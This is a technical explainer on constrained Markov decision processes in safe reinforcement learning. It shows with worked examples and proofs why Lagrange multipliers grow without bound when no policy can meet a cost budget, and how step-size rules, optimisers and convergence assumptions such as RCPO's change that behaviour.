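# Lagrange multiplier divergence in safe reinforcement learning when no policy can meet the cost budget

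## Cost budgets, multipliers and what makes a budget unsatisfiable

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on something unwanted, such as collisions or time spent in a forbidden area. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward and raise the penalty's weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. This works when some behaviour stays within the limit, but if none does, the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely.

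### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At every step an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and incurs a cost, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state. Rewards and costs t steps ahead count for γ^t times their face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return J_R(π) is the average discounted total of rewards under the policy, and the expected cost J_C(π) is the same average for costs. The cost budget d is the largest expected cost that the designer allows. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

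maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

with a separate cost function and limit for each requirement where there are several. The policies that meet every limit make up the feasible set. A budget is unsatisfiable, or infeasible in the language of optimisation, when no policy meets it.

The budget applies to an average, so a policy with an expected cost of 2 may still incur a cost of 10 in a single episode. Averaging also gives randomised policies a role they lack in ordinary reinforcement learning. A CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy (*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, 2023), because the best use of a budget can require mixing a low-cost action and a high-cost one with specific probabilities.

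Every policy has an occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Expected cost is a linear function of these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can produce form a bounded region with flat sides. The frequencies that satisfy the cost budgets form a second region. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define a problem as infeasible when the two regions have no point in common.

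### The multiplier

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the right multiple is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and when the weight was 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

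A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. The Lagrangian combines the two quantities:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The usual formulation, set out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores each policy by the lowest value of L over all λ ≥ 0 and looks for the policy with the highest score. For a policy over budget, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without limit and the score is minus infinity. For a policy within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain return. The highest-scoring policy within budget therefore solves the original problem. If no policy is within budget, every policy scores minus infinity. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) assigns the same value to an infeasible problem.

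Primal-dual methods look for the solution by alternating two steps. One improves the policy for the current λ, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the cost, weighted by λ, taken off the reward. The other moves λ by the measured violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the plain reading of the rule. Overspending raises λ, so the constraint weighs more in the next round of policy training; underspending lowers λ and leaves more weight on the reward. Each budget has a multiplier of its own. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) the policy learns on a fast timescale while λ rises slowly, until the policy satisfies the constraint. That stopping rule presupposes a policy that can.

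The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies at a given λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that D is convex and never less than the best return achievable within the budget. Its slope at λ is d − J_C(π), where π is the policy that maximises L at that λ, so the multiplier update is a gradient descent step on D.

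### A problem with one decision

A problem with a single decision is small enough to solve by hand. The agent takes a risky action with probability p and a cautious one otherwise. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 5, while the cautious action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 2. The expected reward is therefore p, and the expected cost is 2 + 3p.

Set the budget at 2.5. The condition 2 + 3p ≤ 2.5 gives p ≤ 1/6, and since the reward grows with p, the best policy is p = 1/6, with a return of 1/6. To find the multiplier, write out the Lagrangian:

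L = p − λ(2 + 3p − 2.5) = p(1 − 3λ) + 0.5λ.

When λ is below 1/3, the factor 1 − 3λ is positive and the best response is p = 1, which exceeds the cost budget by 2.5 and drives λ up. When λ is above 1/3, the best response is p = 0, which is under the budget by 0.5 and brings λ down. The equilibrium is λ = 1/3, where the extra reward from taking slightly more risk equals the extra penalty. The dual function is 1 − 2.5λ below that point and 0.5λ above it. Its minimum is 1/6, which is also the best return achievable within the budget.

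At λ = 1/3, L equals 1/6 for every p, so maximising L does not determine p. The requirement that λ stop changing gives p = 1/6. The same flatness appears in CMDPs generally. Grontas and colleagues observe that recovering a policy from the optimal multipliers is in general no easier than solving the original problem, and that many algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies seen during training. An oscillating multiplier therefore does not prove that the budget is unsatisfiable.

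### Minimum violation and Slater's condition

The minimum violation is the lowest cost any policy can reach, minus the budget. The lowest cost in the risky-action problem is 2, so a budget of 1 has a minimum violation of 1. If the minimum violation is positive, the budget is unsatisfiable, and the designer would have to raise it by that amount. A single subtraction is not enough when several budgets interact, so Grontas and colleagues use the shortest shift of the constraint region that makes it touch the region of achievable occupancy measures. The direction of the shift indicates how to relax the constraints.

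Slater's condition is the assumption that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. For a single budget, it holds exactly when the minimum violation is negative. Theorists call the margin the Slater constant. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines it for a utility that must reach a threshold, as the best achievable value minus the threshold. For a cost budget, this is the minimum violation with its sign reversed.

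Convergence proofs rely on Slater's condition partly because it lets them optimize over λ without changing the optimal value. Paternain and colleagues proved that with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, the minimum of the dual function equals the best return within the budget, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof uses the fact that any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, which makes the best return a concave function of the budgets.

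The condition also keeps the optimal multiplier finite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, derive the bound in two lines. Suppose a policy π̄ underspends the budget by ξ. At the optimal multiplier λ\*, the dual function equals the return of the optimal policy π\*. It is also at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄, which is J_R(π̄) + λ\*ξ. Hence

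λ\* ≤ (J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ.

With a budget of 2.5, the cautious policy has ξ = 0.5 and a return of 0. The bound is (1/6)/0.5 = 1/3, which in this case is the exact answer. When ξ is 0, the bound gives no information.

| Budget d | Allowed p | Minimum violation | Slater's condition | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 to 1/6 | −0.5 | holds | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 only | 0 | fails | any value from 1/3 upwards |
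| 1 | none | 1 | fails | none |

The middle row is easy to mistake for the bottom one. A budget of 2 is satisfiable, but only by giving up all reward. Once the multiplier has overshot 1/3, it does not come back down, because the cautious policy's cost exactly equals the budget and the update is zero. With a budget of 1, even the cautious policy exceeds the budget by 1, so every update adds at least η to λ.

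### Five situations that share a name

Researchers apply the word "infeasible" to problems, states, policies and single updates. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), for instance, a policy is infeasible when its feasible set of states is empty. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work uses inconsistent terminology, and they trace infeasibility to imperfect policy training and improper constraint design. Explaining a rising multiplier requires finer distinctions than these.

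In the simplest case, no policy at all can meet the budget. Suppose a delivery drone incurs one unit of cost for each minute it flies over houses, and every route to its destination crosses houses for at least two minutes. No network can then meet a budget of one unit, however long it is trained. This assumes the drone has to fly. If it can stay on the ground at no cost, it can meet the budget by not making the delivery.

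Sometimes a suitable policy exists but the network can't represent it. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) contains an example with one state, two actions and two kinds of cost. The first action incurs 1 unit of the first cost and none of the second, and the other action does the reverse. With γ = 1/2, the two discounted totals always add up to 2. If each cost has a budget of 1, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step meets both budgets exactly. A network that outputs one fixed action for the state incurs 2 units of one cost and none of the other, so it always exceeds one of the budgets. Software can use the same word for this kind of failure as for the drone's. The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) outputs "infeasible" when no deterministic policy fits the budget,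 even if a randomized one would.

Richer networks narrow this gap but don't fully close it. Suppose a class of networks can imitate any policy to within ε in every state, but contains no policy within budget. Paternain and colleagues show that no policy at all can then come in under the budget by Bε/(1 − γ) or more, where B bounds the cost per step. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and B = 1, that margin is one unit of discounted cost, which matters when the budget is small. They add that commonly used networks often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they may not be able to imitate every policy.

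Budgets can also be achievable individually but not together. This happens in the coin-tossing example if a cautious designer lowers both budgets even slightly, because the costs still add up to 2 while the budgets add up to less. In a larger example, Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where 5 per cent of moves go astray. They limited both the discounted chance of a collision and a path-length score that is 1 for an agent that never arrives. An agent that ignores the obstacles can bring the path score down to 0.396, so a limit of 0.9 is generous. That limit could be met together with a collision limit of 2 in 10,000, but not with one of 2 in 100,000. The stricter collision limit also looks achievable alone, since the agent can wander in a part of the grid without obstacles.

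Constraints can conflict without being jointly infeasible. In the driving example of *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), staying in the lane and staying above a minimum speed pull the current policy in opposite directions. A policy may still satisfy both requirements, and the paper treats such conflicts as not inherently a problem.

In other tasks, whether any policy can meet the budget depends on where the agent starts. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of emergency braking. A car that can decelerate at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. At that speed, a car 30 metres from an obstacle will collide with it under any policy, although it has not yet hit anything. The paper calls a state infeasible when every policy's expected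 cost from that state exceeds the budget d.

An ordinary CMDP budget averages over starting states, so it can hide those where cost is unavoidable. Suppose one starting state in ten incurs a cost of 1 under every policy, while the others incur none under a good policy. The lowest expected cost is then 0.1, so a budget of 0.2 is satisfiable but a budget of 0.05 is not. Changing the mix of starting states changes the minimum violation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which it also changes the best policy.

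Finally, the current policy may be too far from the feasible set to reach it in one update. Many algorithms confine each update to a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move. In the risky-action problem, suppose the budget is 2.5, the policy is at p = 0.8 and p may change by at most 0.1 per update. The cost is 4.4, and the best permitted update lowers it only to 4.1, so meeting the budget takes seven updates. Achiam and colleagues describe such an update as infeasible and replace it with a recovery step that only lowers cost. More training solves this problem, as it does for the undertrained policies that Yang and colleagues discuss. In their braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps broke its constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps kept within it.

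The update for λ takes in nothing except the measured violation, and that number can be positive in any of these situations.

### How such budgets get set

A careful designer would first find the lowest achievable cost and set the budget above it. When the state space is small and the dynamics are known, a single linear program can find this cost. In reinforcement learning the dynamics are unknown, so finding it takes a separate training run. Fitting a threshold to every starting state is harder still. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this would require knowing beforehand the smallest cost of reaching the goal from each state.

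Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Ding, Zhang and colleagues regard Slater's condition as mild, because designers usually know a policy that stays strictly under the budget. That seems fair for a robot that can incur zero cost by standing still. But a paper Ding wrote with Huan and Ribeiro in the same year lists cases where nobody can check feasibility in advance: a fixed resource that a planner has yet to divide among users, thresholds that represent people's varying preferences, and robots whose real safety constraints differ from those in training.

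Cost budgets are often set by convention. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used suite of simulated tasks, lists a default cost limit of 25 for many algorithms. Experimenters usually adjust the limit to the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that under a uniform limit of 20, every method's returns fell to near zero on two tasks, Push and Button. The limit was still satisfiable, since PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the popular training algorithm PPO, finished with costs of 19.82 and 18.50. Lost reward alone therefore doesn't show that a budget is unsatisfiable, because the budget may only be tight.

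A safety goal can also determine the budget. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the limit to 0 for all the competing methods, to aim for almost-sure safety. Where costs cannot be negative, no policy can have a cost below 0, so Slater's condition fails, and a single unavoidable collision from a bad starting position makes the budget unsatisfiable. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised the limit to 0.5 because PPO-Lagrangian and Achiam's method seemed to struggle with smaller positive limits. In two of the environments, Achiam's method then settled roughly within 0.5, while PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly. Three runs per setting are weak evidence, but PPO-Lagrangian seems to have learned slowly on a budget that another method could meet.

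A budget can also be satisfiable when the designer sets it and become unsatisfiable later. If wear on the machine raises the cost of the cautious action from 2 to 2.7, a budget of 2.5 can no longer be met, and the smallest possible violation is 0.2. Deliberate safety margins have a similar effect. Achiam and colleagues add a term to the cost for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state, which helps their agents respect the true limit but also raises the lowest cost that the algorithm can measure.

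Errors in the cost signal can make a satisfiable budget look unsatisfiable. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the limit is known, but the algorithm has to infer the cost function from evaluators' judgements of what is safe. Suppose a learned cost function overstates every cost in the risky-action problem by 0.6. The lowest measured cost rises from 2 to 2.6, so λ keeps growing under a budget of 2.5, even though the cautious policy meets it. Errors that average out to zero do less harm because they make λ fluctuate without pushing it steadily upwards. If the learned function understates costs, λ settles while the policy's true cost is still over budget.

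## Why the multiplier grows without bound

### One unsatisfiable budget

Suppose a single budget is unsatisfiable, with minimum violation v. Every policy then costs at least d + v, and so does whichever policy the agent happens to have at a given update. The update adds η(J_C(π) − d) to λ, which is at least ηv, and the max(0, ·) in the rule can only raise the result. After k updates, therefore,

λ_k ≥ λ_0 + ηkv.

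The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learns, so it holds for any optimiser. More training doesn't help, because every policy exceeds the budget by at least a fixed amount. *CSPO* (2026) describes the multiplier in standard primal-dual methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, as accumulating constraint violation over iterations. When no policy can meet the budget, violation keeps accumulating and the multiplier keeps growing.

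Noise in the cost estimates has little effect on the multiplier's long-run growth. If each measurement has an independent, zero-mean error with standard deviation σ, then after k updates with step size η, the accumulated error in λ is about ησ√k, while the minimum violation v contributes ηkv. The growth exceeds the noise after roughly (σ/v)² updates.

The growth is also no faster than linear when costs are bounded, since no update can add more than η times the largest possible violation. For an agent that maximises L exactly at each λ, the rate even settles down to ηv. To see this, compare the maximising policy π with the policy π_min that has the lowest cost. Because π scores at least as high on L,

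λ(J_C(π) − J_C(π_min)) ≤ J_R(π) − J_R(π_min) ≤ R,

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest returns. The violation of π therefore exceeds v by at most R/λ, and this excess vanishes as λ rises.

In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, η = 0.05 and λ starting at 0, the agent's best response is at first the risky action. This exceeds the budget by 4, so λ rises to 0.2. That is still below 1/3, so the agent takes the risky action again and λ rises to 0.4. From then on the agent always takes the cautious action, which exceeds the budget by 1, so every update adds 0.05 to λ. After 1,000 updates λ is 50.3.

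### Several budgets at once

With several budgets, a weighted sum of the multipliers rises at every update, but no single multiplier has to, because the agent can meet one budget while exceeding another.

Write x_i for the amount by which a policy exceeds budget i, and collect these violations in a vector x. Because the occupancy measures form a convex and compact set, as Paternain and colleagues note, and costs are linear in them, the achievable violation vectors form a convex and compact set too. If the budgets are jointly unsatisfiable, every achievable vector has at least one positive entry, so this set does not touch the set of vectors with no positive entry. Two convex sets that do not touch, one of them compact and the other closed, have a plane strictly between them. In other words, there are weights w_i and a number m > 0 such that

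w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n ≥ m for every policy.

None of the weights can be negative. If one were, letting the corresponding entry go to minus infinity would make the weighted sum arbitrarily large for points on the other side of the plane. Each update therefore raises w_1λ_1 + … + w_nλ_n by at least ηm, and clipping at zero can only increase the sum further. If the weights add up to 1, the largest multiplier is at least as large as the weighted sum, so it also grows without bound. With the best choice of weights, m equals the smallest value that any policy can achieve for its largest violation.

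In the coin-tossing example, the two discounted costs always add up to 2. If each has a budget of 0.9 and reward is ignored, equal weights give m = 0.1, the amount by which a fair coin exceeds each budget. An agent that responds to the current multipliers alternates between the two actions instead. In units of η, the two multipliers are then (1.1, 0), (0.2, 1.1), (1.3, 0.2), (0.4, 1.3) and so on. Each multiplier falls by 0.9 at every other update, which could look like ordinary oscillation on a plot, but their sum rises by 0.2 from each pair to the next.

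The argument for several budgets needs convexity, which a restricted network can lose. If both budgets are raised to 1.1 and the network can represent only policies that always take the same action, the problem is unsatisfiable for this network, because neither action meets both budgets. But the agent alternates between the two actions, and their average costs are within both budgets. The multipliers therefore alternate between (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), again in units of η, and never grow. This exception cannot arise with one budget, because an average of costs that all exceed the budget exceeds it too.

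### A dual function with no lowest point

The multiplier update is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ), so the same growth must show up in the shape of D. Let R_max be the highest return that any policy can reach. If every policy exceeds the budget by at least v, no policy can score more than R_max − λv on the Lagrangian, and hence

D(λ) ≤ R_max − λv.

The right-hand side is a straight line in λ that falls to minus infinity. For the budget of 1, D is 1 − 4λ up to λ = 1/3 and −λ after that. Gradient descent keeps lowering D by increasing λ and never reaches a minimum.

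Paternain and colleagues encounter this case when they bound what an agent loses by using a neural network in place of an arbitrary policy. Their bound is proportional to the network's approximation error ε and to the size of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. They observe that if the network cannot meet the constraints, its dual problem has the value minus infinity. The tighter problem is then infeasible for every policy, and its multiplier has infinite norm. The bound still holds, but only because both sides are minus infinity. Their conclusion that a good network loses almost nothing therefore applies only when the network can meet the constraints.

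Calling the optimal multiplier "infinite" means that no finite λ minimises D, so λ would not reach an optimal value however long training ran.

### What keeps the multiplier finite

When some policy π̄ has a cost ξ below the budget, the dual function D(λ) is at least J_R(π̄) + λξ, which increases with λ. This gives the Slater bound, λ\* ≤ (J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̄))/ξ. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that, for any level a, every λ with D(λ) ≤ a is at most (a − J_R(π̄))/ξ. The multipliers at which D is close to its minimum are therefore also bounded.

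With one budget, λ therefore stays bounded if the agent finds the best response each time. D is convex, so it cannot slope downwards to the right of its minimum. Its slope there is d − J_C(π), where π is the best response. Since this is not negative, π is within budget and the update does not raise λ. λ can overshoot the largest minimising value by at most one step.

With a budget of 2.5 in the same simulation (η = 0.05, starting from λ = 0), the risky action adds 0.125 to λ and the cautious action subtracts 0.025. After a few updates, λ enters a cycle in which it jumps from 0.325 to 0.45 and then returns in five equal steps. The agent takes the risky action in one update out of six, which matches the optimal probability of 1/6, although no single policy in the cycle uses that probability.

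The bound also holds for several constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies sensor scheduling with limits on how often each sensor may transmit, and it has a reference policy that stays below every limit by at least σ. The sum of the optimal multipliers is then at most the extra cost of the reference policy over the optimal one, divided by σ.

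The same paper shows how a small margin slows training. During dual updates, it limits the sum of the multipliers to at most Λ, which is inversely proportional to the margin σ. After N updates, the gap between the best dual value found and the optimum is at most proportional to Λ/√N. Halving the margin doubles Λ, so the same accuracy takes four times as many updates. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, find a similar dependence for the amount of data. Their sample bound does not involve the margin if the learned policy may violate the constraints slightly, but if the policy must meet every constraint, the bound grows with the inverse square of the margin (the Slater constant) and becomes infinite when the margin is zero.

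### When the budget equals the lowest achievable cost

A zero margin lies between the two cases. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 2, λ stops growing once it has passed 1/3, but it behaves differently when the trade-off is smoother.

Let the agent choose a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost 2 + 3a². The budget is again 2, so only a = 0 satisfies it. For λ above 1/6, the agent maximises a − 3λa² by choosing a = 1/(6λ), which is small but never zero. Its violation is 3a² = 1/(12λ²), so the update is

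λ ← λ + η/(12λ²).

Treating the updates as continuous gives λ³ ≈ ηk/4, so λ grows as the cube root of the number of updates, k. In this range the dual function is 1/(12λ), which approaches the best achievable return, 0, as λ increases but never reaches it. No multiplier is therefore optimal, even though the budget is satisfiable and the dual function is bounded below.

When v = 0, the R/λ bound from the linear-growth proof implies that no update adds more than ηR/λ to λ, so λ grows at most in proportion to √k. If the cost is 2 + 3a^q for some power q above 1, λ grows as k^((q − 1)/(2q − 1)). The exponent is 1/3 for q = 2 and approaches 1/2 for large q.

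| Problem, with η = 0.05 and λ starting at 0 | Dual function | λ after 1,000 updates | λ after 1,000,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, budget 2.5 | reaches a minimum | between 0.325 and 0.45 | between 0.325 and 0.45 |
| Continuous action, budget 2 | approaches a limit without reaching it | 2.3 | 23 |
| Risky action, budget 1 | falls to minus infinity | 50.3 | about 50,000 |

The slow growth requires a curved trade-off between reward and cost. With finitely many states and actions, the dual function is made of linear pieces, a property that *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* uses in its algorithm. Such a function reaches a minimum if it is bounded below. Robots usually have continuous actions, though, so an agent can keep exceeding the budget by ever smaller amounts in exchange for ever smaller rewards.

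Raising the budget in the continuous problem slightly, to 2 + ξ, makes the multiplier converge slowly instead of growing slowly without bound. The optimal multiplier λ\* is then 1/(2√(3ξ)), or about 2.9 for ξ = 0.01. The Slater bound, 1/√(3ξ), is twice λ\*. Paternain and colleagues bound the number of dual updates needed to come within a tolerance ε of the final neighbourhood by (λ_0 − λ\*)²/(2ηε), which is infinite when λ\* is infinite. With ξ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 8,300 updates for this problem, compared with 111 for the risky-action problem with a budget of 2.5.

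### How the update rule changes the curve

The multiplier grows linearly under the plain update with a constant step size. Other update rules produce very different curves for the same unsatisfiable budget.

Convergence theorems usually require shrinking step sizes η_k whose sum is infinite, so that λ can move any distance, and whose squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The growth bound then becomes λ_0 + v(η_1 + … + η_k). Because the sum of the steps is infinite, λ still diverges, but with steps of η/k it grows only like the logarithm of k. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) relies on these conditions and guarantees a feasible policy only for starting states whose optimal multiplier is finite.

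Practical step-size schedules need not follow the theory. In the robotics experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, the step size for λ started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and was multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ after each update to avoid oscillations. Steps that shrink geometrically have a finite sum, here 500, so λ could never have risen by more than 500 times the largest violation. The runs were far too short for that cap to matter. The constraint was on average torque, with the threshold between 0 and 1. Even an update at each of the million samples, with a violation of 1 every time, would have raised λ to only 0.5, so λ would have looked almost flat even if no policy could meet the constraint.

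Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, can make λ grow as fast for small violations as for large ones. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The gradient for λ is the violation v, so when v is steady and has little noise, the ratio is close to 1 and λ rises by about the learning rate η per update, whether v is 0.01 or 10. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the increment is roughly ηv/√(v² + σ²), which is small when σ is much larger than v. Adam can also make the boundary case hard to distinguish from an infeasible one. In the continuous-action problem the violation shrinks slowly, so the ratio returns to about 1 once the large early violations have faded from the averages. The multiplier then rises almost linearly, even though the budget is satisfiable.

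Some implementations keep λ positive by writing it as e^u and training u. If each update adds η times the violation to u, it multiplies λ by at least e^(ηv), so λ grows exponentially. If the code instead differentiates the whole penalty with respect to u, the chain rule adds a factor of λ, so u grows faster as λ grows. In the continuous-time approximation, λ then reaches infinity after about 1/(ηvλ_0) updates. Writing λ as log(1 + e^u) avoids this acceleration because that function is nearly linear for large u.

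The next table applies these rules to a constant violation v, as in the risky-action problem once the agent has become cautious. Its numbers are for v = 1, η = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.4.

| Update rule | Growth of λ | λ after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step η | λ_0 + ηvk | 50.4 |
| Step η/k | logarithmic in k | 0.77 |
| Adam, little noise | about λ_0 + ηk | about 50 |
| λ = e^u, u moved by the violation | λ_0 e^(ηvk) | 2 × 10²¹ |
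| λ = e^u, full gradient | faster than exponential | numerical overflow within 60 updates |

Readers cannot always tell from a published description which curve to expect. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced the Safety Gym tasks and the PPO-Lagrangian baseline, describes training as gradient ascent on the policy parameters and descent on λ. That description fits every row of the table except perhaps the one that drops the factor of λ.

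The code of OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, stores λ directly and sets the loss to −λ times the violation, so there is no exponential. It then updates λ with the PyTorch optimiser named in the configuration file and clips negative values to zero, with no upper limit by default. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the plain update rule with a constant step size and lists the optimiser as a separate setting. With Adam, λ will therefore follow a different curve from the one the documented formula implies.

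Plain gradient ascent and Adam can produce very different multipliers at realistic settings. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe for 35 million steps, with 20,000 steps per round of training, which gives 1,750 multiplier updates at one per round. They started λ at 1 with a step size of 0.035, and describe the update as gradient ascent. If no policy could meet the budget in such a run, plain gradient ascent would take λ to at least 7 for a minimum violation of 0.1, and to at least 613 for a minimum violation of 10. Adam would take it to about 62 in both cases. For comparison, they used fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 to map the trade-off between return and cost.

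They also tested a PID controller, a rule from control engineering that sets λ from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the latest change in cost. When the violation is constant, the first term is constant and the third is zero, but the accumulated violation keeps growing. λ therefore diverges on an unsatisfiable budget, as it does under the plain rule. The coefficient on the accumulated violation was 0.0001 in these experiments, so λ would climb 350 times more slowly than under the plain rule.

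That slow climb had a visible effect on a task whose budget could be met. On Goal, a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues report a final cost of 9.06 for the plain rule and 27.47 for the PID controller, averaged over ten runs. The PID agents earned more than three times the return, 22.34 against 6.62. They probably exceeded the limit because the coefficient was so small that a violation of about 17 at each of 1,750 updates would add only 3 to λ. Spoor and colleagues tried a single PID configuration, so the result reflects these coefficients more than PID control in general.

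### What the convergence proof for RCPO assumes

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) proves that training ends at a policy within the constraint. λ diverges when no such policy exists, so one of the proof's assumptions must rule out that case.

The proof separates the two updates by speed. The step sizes for λ and for the policy both satisfy the standard conditions, and the ratio of the first to the second goes to zero. While the policy learns, λ barely moves, so the proof treats it as fixed. The policy parameters θ then follow the gradient of the Lagrangian to a local optimum θ(λ). On the slower timescale, the policy has in effect already reached θ(λ) whenever λ changes. Averaging out the noise leaves a differential equation,

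dλ/dt = J_C(θ(λ)) − d,

with λ confined to a range from 0 to λ_max. With a finite λ_max, the pair converges to a fixed point. If the budget is unsatisfiable, the right-hand side is always at least v, so the only place λ can come to rest is the cap itself.

To show that the fixed point satisfies the constraint, RCPO assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. This assumption excludes budgets that no policy can meet. The algorithm keeps θ in a closed and bounded region, so a continuous cost function has a lowest value there. That minimum is also a local minimum, so by assumption it is within budget.

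The assumption also excludes some satisfiable budgets. For example, a network's expected cost could have two valleys, with lowest costs of 2 and 1, when the budget is 1.5. An agent that starts in the first valley follows the cost gradient to the bottom and stays there. Raising λ makes the gradient steeper without changing its direction, so the agent never crosses to the second valley. The multiplier then grows by 0.5η at every update and diverges, just as it would if no policy could meet the budget.

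*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* calls the assumption the minimal requirement for guaranteeing that a gradient method reaches a feasible policy. Without it, the method is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may violate the constraint.

Under this assumption, RCPO allows λ_max to be infinite. It also requires λ and θ to stay bounded, which the paper calls the standard stability assumption for the iterates. A finite λ_max guarantees this for λ, but without one it must be proved. In the continuous-action problem with a budget of 2, λ grows forever even though the only local minimum of the cost, a = 0, is feasible. The policy approaches a = 0, so its cost gets arbitrarily close to the budget, but the policy and multiplier together have no fixed point to converge to.

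In the full RCPO algorithm, λ can also diverge when some policy does meet the limit. RCPO can handle constraints on an average over time, but it trains the policy on a discounted penalty, which is easier to estimate, and updates λ with the original constraint. Suppose one policy incurs costs of 1, 0, 0, 0 over four steps and another incurs 0, 1, 1, 1. With γ = 1/2, their discounted costs are 1 and 0.875, so a large λ favours the second policy. Their average costs are 0.25 and 0.75. If the limit is 0.5, the agent settles on the second policy, which violates it, and λ rises indefinitely. The convergence theorem excludes this case by assuming that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original constraint. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* gives the example of a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque minimises both the original cost and the discounted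 penalty, and it is within the limit, so the guarantee holds if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point. The delivery drone has no such policy, because it has to fly over houses. Where the assumption fails, the paper suggests estimating the gradient of the original constraint directly from complete episodes, which gives noisier estimates and requires more data.

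## What a growing multiplier does to the policy and to training

When no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps growing, but the policy may still converge. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, the agent takes the cautious action at every update after the second, however large λ becomes. Real training runs usually go worse because the agent's estimates are noisy and its policy updates are inexact, and a large λ magnifies both kinds of error.

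### Where an ideal agent ends up

The policy settles in the same way in every CMDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that the agent solves each penalised problem exactly. Let π_min be a policy with the lowest possible cost and, if several tie, one with the highest return among them. A costlier policy π beats π_min on the Lagrangian only while

λ < (J_R(π) − J_R(π_min)) / (J_C(π) − J_C(π_min)).

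There are finitely many deterministic policies, and at every λ at least one of them is a best response, so the largest of these ratios is a finite threshold. When λ exceeds this threshold, every best response has the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest return. In the risky-action problem the threshold is 1/3.

With a single budget, this is also the policy that a designer would get by raising the budget by the minimum violation, so an ideal agent still behaves sensibly when the budget is impossible to meet. For example, if every route takes the delivery drone over houses for at least two minutes, the drone still picks the fastest of the two-minute routes as λ goes to infinity. How much reward the agent still earns depends on the task. The drone makes its delivery, whereas the cautious action earns nothing.

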